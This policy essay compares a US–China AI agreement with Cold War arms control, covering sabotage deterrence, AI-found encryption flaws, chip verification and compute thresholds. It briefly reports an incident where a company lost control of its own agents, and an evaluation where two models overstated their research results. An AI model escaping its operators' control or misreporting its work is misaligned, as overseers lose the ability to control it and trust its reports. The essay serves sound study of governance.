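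Delaney's later review estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would do enough damage to delay American development by six months or more. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These figures are personal judgments, but they show how a plausible argument weakens when it depends on three uncertain steps.

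A country could also try to escape the threat by dispersing or burying its data centres, at great expense. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats to bomb them, which would be dangerously unstable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by Frelinger and Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, nevertheless recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would be less attractive. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by their colleague Mazarr, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint. Following this advice would reduce the vulnerability on which MAIM relies.

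The United States would also have more to lose from sabotage than China, because it has several times as much computing power. Other countries could attack too. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to do so, because it cannot compete in AI by other means, and an agreement between the United States and China would not remove that threat. Vulnerability to sabotage is therefore a weak substitute for nuclear vulnerability, though fear of sabotage could still push governments towards inspections that would reassure both sides.

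### Cyberattacks and weaknesses in encryption

Companies and officials have taken cyberattacks more seriously than any other AI danger in 2026. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other essential services (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)).

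The cryptography findings could affect far more people. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* had already described an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The company told HAWK's designers about the attack before publishing it. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described the weaknesses as flaws in the underlying mathematics and said they were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the algorithms affected, and they restricted access to the findings.

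American officials described the danger inconsistently. On 2 December, a National Security Agency notice called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the mixed messages unsettled markets.

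Banks, hospitals and governments in both countries depend on encryption, so a flaw in its mathematics endangers both, but the first government to learn of it gains an advantage. The two companies told the US government about the flaw and consulted it on what to disclose and when. If Chinese systems use the same mathematics, American officials may know of a flaw in them that Chinese officials have not yet found. The companies added that theirs "are not the only research labs", which suggests the advantage may be brief.

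A country can also repair much of the damage by itself. Newer "post-quantum" encryption uses different mathematics that does not share these weaknesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching to it in the first half of 2027. Because the United States can replace its encryption without a treaty, it has less incentive to negotiate than it had over nuclear missiles, which no country could stop by upgrading its equipment.

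Criminals and terrorists could use AI to launch cyberattacks on either country, which gives the two governments more reason to cooperate. Fearon sees a similar common interest in keeping AI-designed chemical and biological weapons from these groups, and compares it to the superpowers' interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. An agreement of that kind would restrict what others can do with AI without requiring the United States to limit its own frontier models.

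### Could AI end nuclear vulnerability?

Unlike the others, the fourth danger would end mutual vulnerability instead of creating it. An AI that could locate submarines, disable an enemy's communications or design a near-perfect missile defence would protect its owner while leaving its rival vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might make this possible.

Fearon considers a successful first strike unlikely. The attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile missile and hidden warhead at once, with no realistic rehearsal, and better analysis would not stop equipment from failing. The defender could also take countermeasures, few of which require advanced AI. It could use decoys, random movements and command systems cut off from the internet, or move its missile submarines into large lakes, beyond the reach of enemy ships. Against a strong missile defence, it could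 smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance.

His argument assumes that the defender notices the danger and has time to adapt. He accepts that AI could weaken forces as countries currently deploy them, and that rushing to restore deterrence would carry its own risks. He also sets aside the possibility that AI could control people's minds on a large scale, since no policy could protect against that.

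If Fearon is right, the country behind in AI can keep its nuclear deterrent, and the leader cannot gain the total dominance that would justify racing regardless of the consequences. That should make an American government less worried about accepting limits. But it also removes one reason to seek limits, because China's nuclear weapons would still protect China if it fell far behind.

Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe than on what the technology can do. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its deterrent might attack to prevent that, but it might also want an agreement.

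### What the two governments say and do

In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Neither the United States nor China has endorsed a comparable statement about a race to superintelligence, and American statements have mostly suggested the opposite. In January 2025 Trump ordered a policy of sustaining and enhancing American "dominance" in AI. Weeks later, Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could paralyse the technology (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). Bessent told the Wall Street Journal in April 2026, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over", according to the magazine article *MAD problem*.

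Bessent's remark expresses a fear of losing, but mutual vulnerability requires a fear that even the winner would be harmed. There are some signs of this second fear in Washington. Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* described AI guardrails as a key concern of Bessent's after discussions in June. By September, worries about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

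American conduct doesn't fit very well with either the fear of losing the AI race or the fear of an uncontrolled Chinese model. During a US–China meeting in 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each. Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted this as an attempt to preserve business for American companies while still withholding the best chips. Selling a rival up to 750,000 advanced chips would be odd if losing the race meant "game over", or if one uncontrolled Chinese model could threaten American lives. In November the department tightened China's access to chips, which is more consistent with the fear of losing the race than with the fear of an uncontrolled model.

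Chinese leaders talk about the danger more readily than American leaders do. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, they appear more worried about AI than American politicians are, and more open to sharing what they learn. Xi repeated in Shenzhen that AI must stay under human control. But China has let its companies publish powerful open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. That is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of losing control. One possible explanation, from Delaney, is that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

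Even a Chinese leader who feared AI could think that an American proposal to limit it was a trap. *MAD problem* reports that some Chinese commentators regard American talk of safety as a way to control the technology or obtain Chinese secrets. Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, traces some of the official wariness to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century.

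The United States and China have so far taken steps on AI that required little sacrifice, and neither has given up a training run. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union showed during the Cold War that they took nuclear vulnerability seriously by giving up weapons they could have built.

### Could an accident do what the Cuban missile crisis did?

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the superpowers came close to war. Within ten months they had set up a hotline and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. People who want an AI agreement often hope that a frightening accident, short of a disaster, would have a similar effect.

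The crisis probably helped, but it achieved less than this story suggests. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, so the crisis added urgency to a negotiation already under way. The treaty still allowed both countries to test underground and build more weapons, and the Soviet Union later expanded its missile forces greatly. The first limits on long-range missiles came almost ten years later.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the closest AI has come to such a shock. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last. Some technology and government leaders renewed their calls for curbs, according to the Inquirer. Two months later, the United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents. The break-in may have made that easier, but Bessent was interested in guardrails before it happened. Neither country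 limited its models as a result.

Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had faced the same danger at the same time, and each knew the other had. But in July 2026 one American company lost control of its own agents, and Chinese officials could blame American carelessness. A sceptic could also dismiss the break-in as the result of faulty tasks and poor isolation, which a company can fix, whereas nobody could make cities safe from nuclear weapons.

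An accident would be more likely to lead to limits if it hurt both countries and experts on both sides agreed that either country's models could have caused it. It would also have to be mild enough for governments to recover and negotiate. More accidents like the one in July would be more likely to lead to better incident reports, shared testing methods and tighter security than to limits. Similarly, the Cuban missile crisis first led to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

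An incident of unknown origin could make an agreement less likely. If an AI-driven attack shut down hospitals in both countries and neither government could tell whose model had caused it, each might suspect the other. The incident channel announced in September could help prevent retaliation, but only if the two governments had already agreed on when to use it.

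## Whether AI chips and data centres can be counted like missiles

A shared fear of AI would not be enough to support a limit on it, because each government would also need to know whether the other was complying. During the Cold War the superpowers could count each other's missiles, partly because missiles were large and slow to build. Negotiators also chose what to count, left out much that they could not see, and changed bases and weapons to make counting easier.

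### What SALT and START counted

SALT I limited launchers (the silos of land-based missiles and the launch tubes on submarines), not the warheads that do the damage in a nuclear war. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines, but not a spare missile in a shed or the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Inspectors might have found these, but the Soviet Union rejected inspections for fear of espionage, according to Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). That left national technical means, such as satellites, as the only authorised way to check compliance.

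SALT I counted launchers and did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, so they added thousands of warheads while the number of launchers was frozen.

Under START, the two governments agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile and counted every missile of that type at that number, whatever it really carried. The heaviest Soviet missile counted as ten warheads, so the 154 that the treaty allowed counted as 1,540. During test flights, missiles sent back radio signals that helped show how many warheads a type could release. START banned encrypting these signals, with 11 exceptions a year.

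Each side also gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers and their locations, and inspectors visited to check the list, mainly by counting and using tape measures. At a few missile assembly plants, about 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and checked anything leaving the plant that was big enough to hold a banned or limited missile. START's monitors kept watch day and night (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

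New START dropped the permanent watch, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. It also replaced the fixed warhead numbers for missiles with real counts. The host country opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads, so an inspector could count them without seeing their design. Bombers still counted as one warhead each, however many they could carry.

Several rules existed only to help the monitors. The parties agreed not to jam satellites or put nets over mobile missiles. They opened roofs so that satellites could see inside, gave different types of missile visibly different features, and limited the number and size of some buildings.

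Nuclear treaties still did not count everything. No treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia has limited warheads in storage, and the INF Treaty required both sides to destroy missiles but let them keep the nuclear material from the warheads.

The record of catching violations is good but short. Across the INF Treaty, START and New START, Baker found one allegation of a serious secret breach, over a missile that Russia developed in violation of the INF Treaty. The United States accused Russia about five years after development began. That was probably soon enough, because five years after the accusation Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. In Gan's model of an AI pause, by contrast, the response window lasts months.

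### Uranium is a closer parallel

Chips have more in common with uranium than with missiles, because both chips and uranium exist in large numbers of small units and civilian industry depends on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has accounted for nuclear material for decades. Governments declare how much they have and where it is, and inspectors count, weigh and seal the containers, which cameras film between visits.

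Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant amount of material from a site under these full safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret sites while the IAEA was inspecting their declared ones, and some of Iraq's were in buildings next to those being inspected. The inspectors usually learned of secret sites from national intelligence agencies. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, governments drafted a further agreement that lets the IAEA visit undeclared places, and many countries have accepted it.

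An AI agreement would face the same two problems, and the nuclear record suggests that checking a declared stock is much easier than finding an undeclared one. Baker concluded in 2023 that verifying rules on large-scale training could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments developed ways to check chips without exposing secrets and set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later. He estimated that the cost would also be similar. The IAEA was making about 2,900 inspections a year, and the world had between 100 and 1,000 large data centres.

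Baker did this research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. He assumed in his cost estimate that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. If fewer chips would be dangerous, inspectors would have to examine many more chips, and the comparison with nuclear inspections would be less reassuring.

### Following a chip to the data centre

The easiest place to begin counting AI chips is the factory. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Monitors there could compare production records with purchases of materials, read meters on the machines and watch the gates. They could also track the few machines able to print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart think this tracking could prevent secret chip production for years. It would be less likely to do so if China learned to build such machines itself.

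After a chip leaves the factory, a registry would record its serial number, owner and location, and each sale or move would need a new entry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding identity checks on buyers, like those banks make. Its proposal for a "pause button" takes most of its mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, so it is not independent evidence that those mechanisms would work.

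At a declared data centre, inspectors could choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Cameras and seals would show whether anyone had moved chips between visits. This is close to what the IAEA does with nuclear fuel, and it requires no new technology.

Chips sold before the registry began are harder to find. Millions are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Governments would have to trace them through company accounts, declarations and intelligence. As factories make more chips, the untracked ones become a smaller share of the total, but they can still do as much computing as before.

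Satellites would be less useful than they were under SALT I. They can spot a large building site, but probably cannot tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and may confuse either with another industrial building. Electricity records have a similar weakness. One megawatt can power roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and thousands or tens of thousands of data centres worldwide draw at least that much. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise monitors to track the chips rather than rely on finding hidden buildings.

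### Checking what the chips do

Verifying an agreement that limits training would require checking how chips are used as well as counting them. A missile in a silo has one purpose, but a chip can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next, and it looks the same on both days.

Usage logs are the obvious second step. A company would record every job its chips ran, and inspectors would check that the jobs added up to the time available. A data centre with 50,000 chips provides 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 95 per cent of that time, 1.8 million chip-hours remain unexplained, equivalent to 2,500 chips running all month. Whether this gap matters depends on the limit an agreement sets. Over 100 days, 2,500 H100s could do nearly 10^25 operations, which is less than a tenth of one of today's largest training runs but more than eight times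 what Scher and his colleagues' draft treaty would allow.

Inspectors also need to know that the logs are true. They could choose part of a recorded training run at random and repeat it on computers that both governments trust. If the result closely matched the company's, that would be strong evidence that the run happened as recorded. But the company would have to hand over its code and model, which are among its most valuable secrets.

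Sensors on the power supply would expose less. Training a model and using it to answer questions tend to draw power in different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would catch a government determined to disguise one as the other. The readings would be more reliable if an inspector had once been allowed to examine the code while measuring the power it used.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. To train a large model, thousands of chips must keep exchanging large amounts of data, whereas sending a text answer to a customer takes very little. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables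 and install cameras without seeing any code. However, the slow links might prevent the chips from handling images and video, and new training methods could need less communication.

This approach changes the thing being monitored to make it easier to check, as opening roofs did under START. Unlike opening a roof, it would also impose a continuing cost on a commercial business.

### Which checks are ready

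In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design each check and put it into use:

| Check | What it would show | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and owners | Where each chip should be | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors' counts | Whether the chips are there | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | New construction | Under 1 year |
| Joint watch on data centre gates | Whether chips arrive or leave | Under 2 years |
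| Chips that report their own location | Roughly where a chip is, without a visit | 2 to 4 years |
| Tamper-proof monitor attached to each chip | What the chip is doing | 2 to 5 years |

These time estimates assume a political effort like the one the United States made after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. Each period would begin when governments committed to the work, which neither Washington nor Beijing has done.

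*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups the possible checks into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify an agreement by itself, so a cheat who defeated one would still have to get past the others.

1. Security features inside the chips would record what they ran.
2. Devices on the cables between chips would sample the data passing through.
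3. Sensors would measure power use and other physical signs, and trusted computers would compare them with the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes would encourage employees to report violations.
5. Inspectors would interview employees.
6. Intelligence agencies would look for violations on their own.

The last three layers could start with little preparation. Large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named more than 1,200 to one version of Gemini. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which broke a treaty that had no inspectors.

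But these layers depend on someone talking. A government could restrict a secret project to a few people it trusted, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number needed. They suggest regular meetings between employees and inspectors, so that a government could not easily keep a potential whistleblower away from them. American officials may doubt that a Chinese engineer would feel free to speak at such a meeting.

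The first three layers need research. Baker and colleagues think a determined government could probably get round them until that research makes substantial progress. The features inside chips are the furthest from ready. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security of leading companies' chips, sometimes on small budgets, and manufacturers cannot repair many hardware flaws after a chip is made. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The devices in the second and third layers could be added to existing chips, but governments might need millions of them, and each side would have to make sure the other had not hidden spying equipment in the devices.

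Little money has gone into solving these problems. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach, a tamper-proof monitor that could also enforce limits. Funders announced another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025.

Governments could start before every layer of verification is ready. Baker's 2023 study found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union also inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Starting a chip registry now would leave fewer untracked chips to find later.

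### How many chips would have to be missing

Nobody has an exact count of the world's AI chips. Estimates rely largely on sales, and even those for a single product are rough. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate of 500,000 Nvidia H100 shipments in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. The world total is now much larger. Because newer chips are more powerful, researchers often convert the different models into "H100 equivalents".

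Large data centres are easier to identify. According to a survey of AI clusters by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, the largest in the spring of 2025 was built in Memphis by Elon Musk's company xAI and had 200,000 chips and a power demand of 300 megawatts. Companies have built bigger sites since.

The number of smuggled chips is the least certain of these figures. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggled chips would be especially hard to register, since their owners have a reason to hide them even from their own government.

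How much such gaps matter depends on how many chips a forbidden training run would need. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. Suppose a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice and trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip then does

0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 operations.

Dividing the size of the run by this figure gives the number of chips required. The last two columns show that number as a share of a national stock of one million or ten million H100 equivalents, round numbers chosen for illustration.

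| Size of training run | Chips needed | Share of 1 million | Share of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit | 290 | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| 10^27 operations | 290,000 | 29% | 2.9% |

If a country had a million chips and monitors could account for 98 per cent of them, the other 20,000 would be too few for a secret run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. They would be enough to complete the same run in a year, which would take only about 8,000 chips. If the country had ten million chips, monitors would have to account for more than 99.7 per cent of them to rule out even the 100-day run.

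A cap near today's largest runs therefore looks difficult to verify by counting chips alone, though it may be possible in a country with a modest stock. The draft treaty's limit does not look verifiable this way even there, because 290 chips would fall within the error of any national count. That helps explain why the treaty allows unmonitored sites no more than 16 chips. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

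American compliance would also be harder to prove than China's. The American stock of AI chips is several times larger, so a training run of a given size would use a smaller share of it and be easier to miss.

Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If a country had ten million chips, the missing 1.5 per cent could still complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under three weeks. The AI Futures Project could reply that a rival needs much more than one training run to take a decisive lead. Developers also use chips for experiments, failed attempts and running the finished model, and a small hidden programme would have to do all of this while the visible programmes continued.

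Checking chips that are already on the registry takes surprisingly little work. If *M* of *N* registered chips are missing, the number an inspector must ask to see for a chance *p* of finding at least one missing chip is about

ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*).

If 29,000 of a million registered chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see about 80 chosen at random has a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If 290 are missing, the inspector would need to ask for about 7,900 to have the same chance. But an inspector cannot ask to see a chip that was never registered, and the IAEA's worst failures likewise involved nuclear activities that were never declared.

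### Is there anything to inspect?

Some critics argue that inspectors would have nothing to measure in AI. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, whereas no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. They add that methods for explaining what happens inside models do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. Dodge and Hochberg go further and deny that computing time can be inspected or capped.

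Fujimoto and Benz are right about the models, but inspectors could monitor chips and data centres without measuring harm, as they did with nuclear missiles. Nuclear inspectors measured the length of a missile and counted the warheads on it, and left governments to decide how many were too many. Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal to deny China chips depends on similar monitoring, since export controls also require officials to know where chips go.

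The better objection is that a count of chips is a poorer guide to the threat than a count of missiles was. Missile counts were a reasonable guide because a missile's range and the number of warheads it could carry were fairly stable. Chips can be switched to different uses, and better methods keep reducing the number needed for a given task.

This matters least for an agreement to declare large training runs. A registry and inspectors' counts could support one within about a year of a serious decision to begin, although confirming what the declared chips had done would take longer. A cap near the present frontier would also need reliable checks on how chips were used, and most of those checks still require years of research. A ban on much smaller runs would depend mainly on informants and intelligence agencies, because those runs would use too few chips to show up in a count.

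## Software progress that inspectors cannot see

A limit on missiles restricts about the same military capability for years, because an old missile can do little more than it could when new. The United States put the Minuteman III into service in 1970 and still had it in silos when New START lapsed in 2026. Engineers have replaced its engines and guidance, but it can carry at most three warheads. Multiple warheads did weaken SALT I's limit, but they took years of flight tests and new construction, which the other side could follow from outside.

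A compute threshold limits the amount of computation used in a training run, regardless of what the finished model can do. Engineers can get a better model from the same amount of computation by changing the code or data, and an inspector who counts chips would see no difference. Capability can also grow under a fixed threshold if companies run their models for longer, copy stronger models or use AI to speed up research.

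### How fast the need for compute falls

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Some fit a trend line to the models that reached a certain test score with less compute than any earlier model. Others fit a statistical model relating compute, date and performance across many AI models.

Anson Ho and colleagues took the statistical approach in 2024, using language models from 2012 to 2023, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied it to newer models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025. The typical line showed the training compute needed for a given capability falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines showed it falling about 60-fold. Epoch AI published Ho's review of the evidence, *The least understood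 driver of AI progress*, in February 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates and focused mostly on the compute needed to run a model rather than train it.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
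| MIRI, forecast for 2026 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The ranges are wide because companies rarely publish their compute, and some of the trend lines are based on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, a year's improvement would be more than 200 million-fold, which is implausible. Tuning models to well-known tests also makes progress look faster than it is.

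Some of the measured progress may also depend on having more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, attributes 88 per cent of the gains it measured to a new network design, the transformer, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both help more in larger runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works this way, a cap on compute would slow software progress too. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, far below any proposed cap, and did not test improvements in data, which Ho thinks account for much of the progress.

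### What a fixed threshold permits

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a training run at a threshold of *T* operations can produce a model that would have taken *T* × 2^(*t*/*h*) operations at the start. The last column below shows how long it would take for a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations to produce what takes 10^26 today.

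| Compute needed halves every | After one year | After two years | After three years | 10^24 matches today's 10^26 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2× | 4× | 8× | 6.6 years |
| 8 months (about 3-fold a year) | 2.8× | 8× | 23× | 4.4 years |
| 3.6 months (10-fold a year) | 10× | 100× | 1,000× | 2 years |
| 2 months (about 60-fold a year) | 64× | 4,096× | 262,144× | 13 months |

The same arithmetic applies to the 16 chips that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. In 100 days, 16 H100s can do about 5.5 × 10^22 operations. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, then in three years those operations would achieve as much as 1.3 × 10^24 do today, which is more than the treaty would allow anyone to use now. If efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, they would achieve as much as 5.5 × 10^25 do today.

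These figures assume that research continues at its present speed, but an agreement might slow it. A cap on compute would still slow AI down, since the compute used to train leading language models has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Measured on a logarithmic scale, freezing compute removes about 60 per cent of the combined growth in compute and efficiency if efficiency grows threefold a year, and about 40 per cent if it grows tenfold.

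### More computation at the time of use

A "reasoning" model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, so a company can often get better answers by running it for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as a way to improve a system's output, but a threshold on training compute does not count it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. The best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since such models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models are also trained differently, so longer running times do not explain the whole difference.

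Heavy use of a model is easier to detect than a better algorithm because it takes a lot of chips. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if a model became dangerous only after a great deal of computation, only large sites could run it that way, and inspectors would already be watching those. The draft treaty, which Barnett helped write, lets companies run existing models freely on the assumption that these models are not catastrophically dangerous. If running them for longer made them catastrophically dangerous, inspectors would have to check what people were using them for.

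### Distillation and the September advisory

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with about 3 per cent of the compute, according to Epoch AI. The usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. An agreement that counted this way would let a developer pass on the abilities of a model trained above the compute threshold to one trained below it.

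On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies described millions of requests since late 2024, spread across accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection. They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique but said it was the core of the companies' strategy.

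China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), that the charges had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, said American companies had distilled Chinese models extensively, and accused Washington of protecting a monopoly. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but also welcomed the planned talks on AI. The ministry had made a similar reply about Kimi K3 earlier in the year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* that the ministry had denied the distillation while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

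The advisory shows that the US government thinks distillation is narrowing its lead, but not by how much. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents supports the view that Chinese organisations are using distillation partly to offset the limits on chips (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had argued in April that the resulting abilities might not last as American companies got better at blocking distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

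Distillation by itself mainly helps a follower catch up, because copying existing models does not take a developer past the best of them. It is also the channel Americans are most likely to see, because the requests go to American companies' own systems. The exception is open-weight models, which anyone can distill in private.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The laboratory's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed an unusually good result for one Gemini model to more compute and investment. The following month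 Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

Both could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may be doing much of the work that keeps progress steady. But the October report deserves more weight because it was based on measurements, while the later remark was an executive's explanation in an interview.

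Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also from October, tested the ability more directly. Two models tried to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

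AI seems to help more with ordinary engineering. Epoch AI estimated how long the work of 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, they did more than 24 hours' worth of such work on 8 per cent of their working days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. AI models made the estimates, which give only an upper limit on the time saved.

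Tadepalli asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, roughly the situation a freeze on new chips would create. In this model, the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it gets from each chip both have to grow fast enough. The second looks like the tighter limit. Efficiency has grown by about 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, and research staff by 0.86. The ratio, 1.07, is just above the 1.0 needed for each round of progress to sustain the next, but it could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52.

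Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli does not treat that figure as the probability of runaway progress, because the inputs are too uncertain and describe past development. The simulations also leave out the compute that researchers need to run experiments and train new models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, so a cap on training might prevent the acceleration that the simulations allow.

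### Fear of Chinese gains and confidence in an American lead

An American official could trust China to obey a compute threshold and still think the treaty worthless, because software progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a threshold might stay useful for several years. If it halves every two months, China could legally reach today's frontier in little more than a year. The published ranges include both rates, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could each cite a credible estimate.

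An equal cap would also remove the American advantage in compute, so the two countries would compete mainly on methods. Chinese companies have had years of practice at doing more with fewer chips. During the Cold War, American sensors could track Soviet missiles through their test flights. Under an AI agreement, American officials might learn of a better Chinese training method only when a model using it appeared, or not at all.

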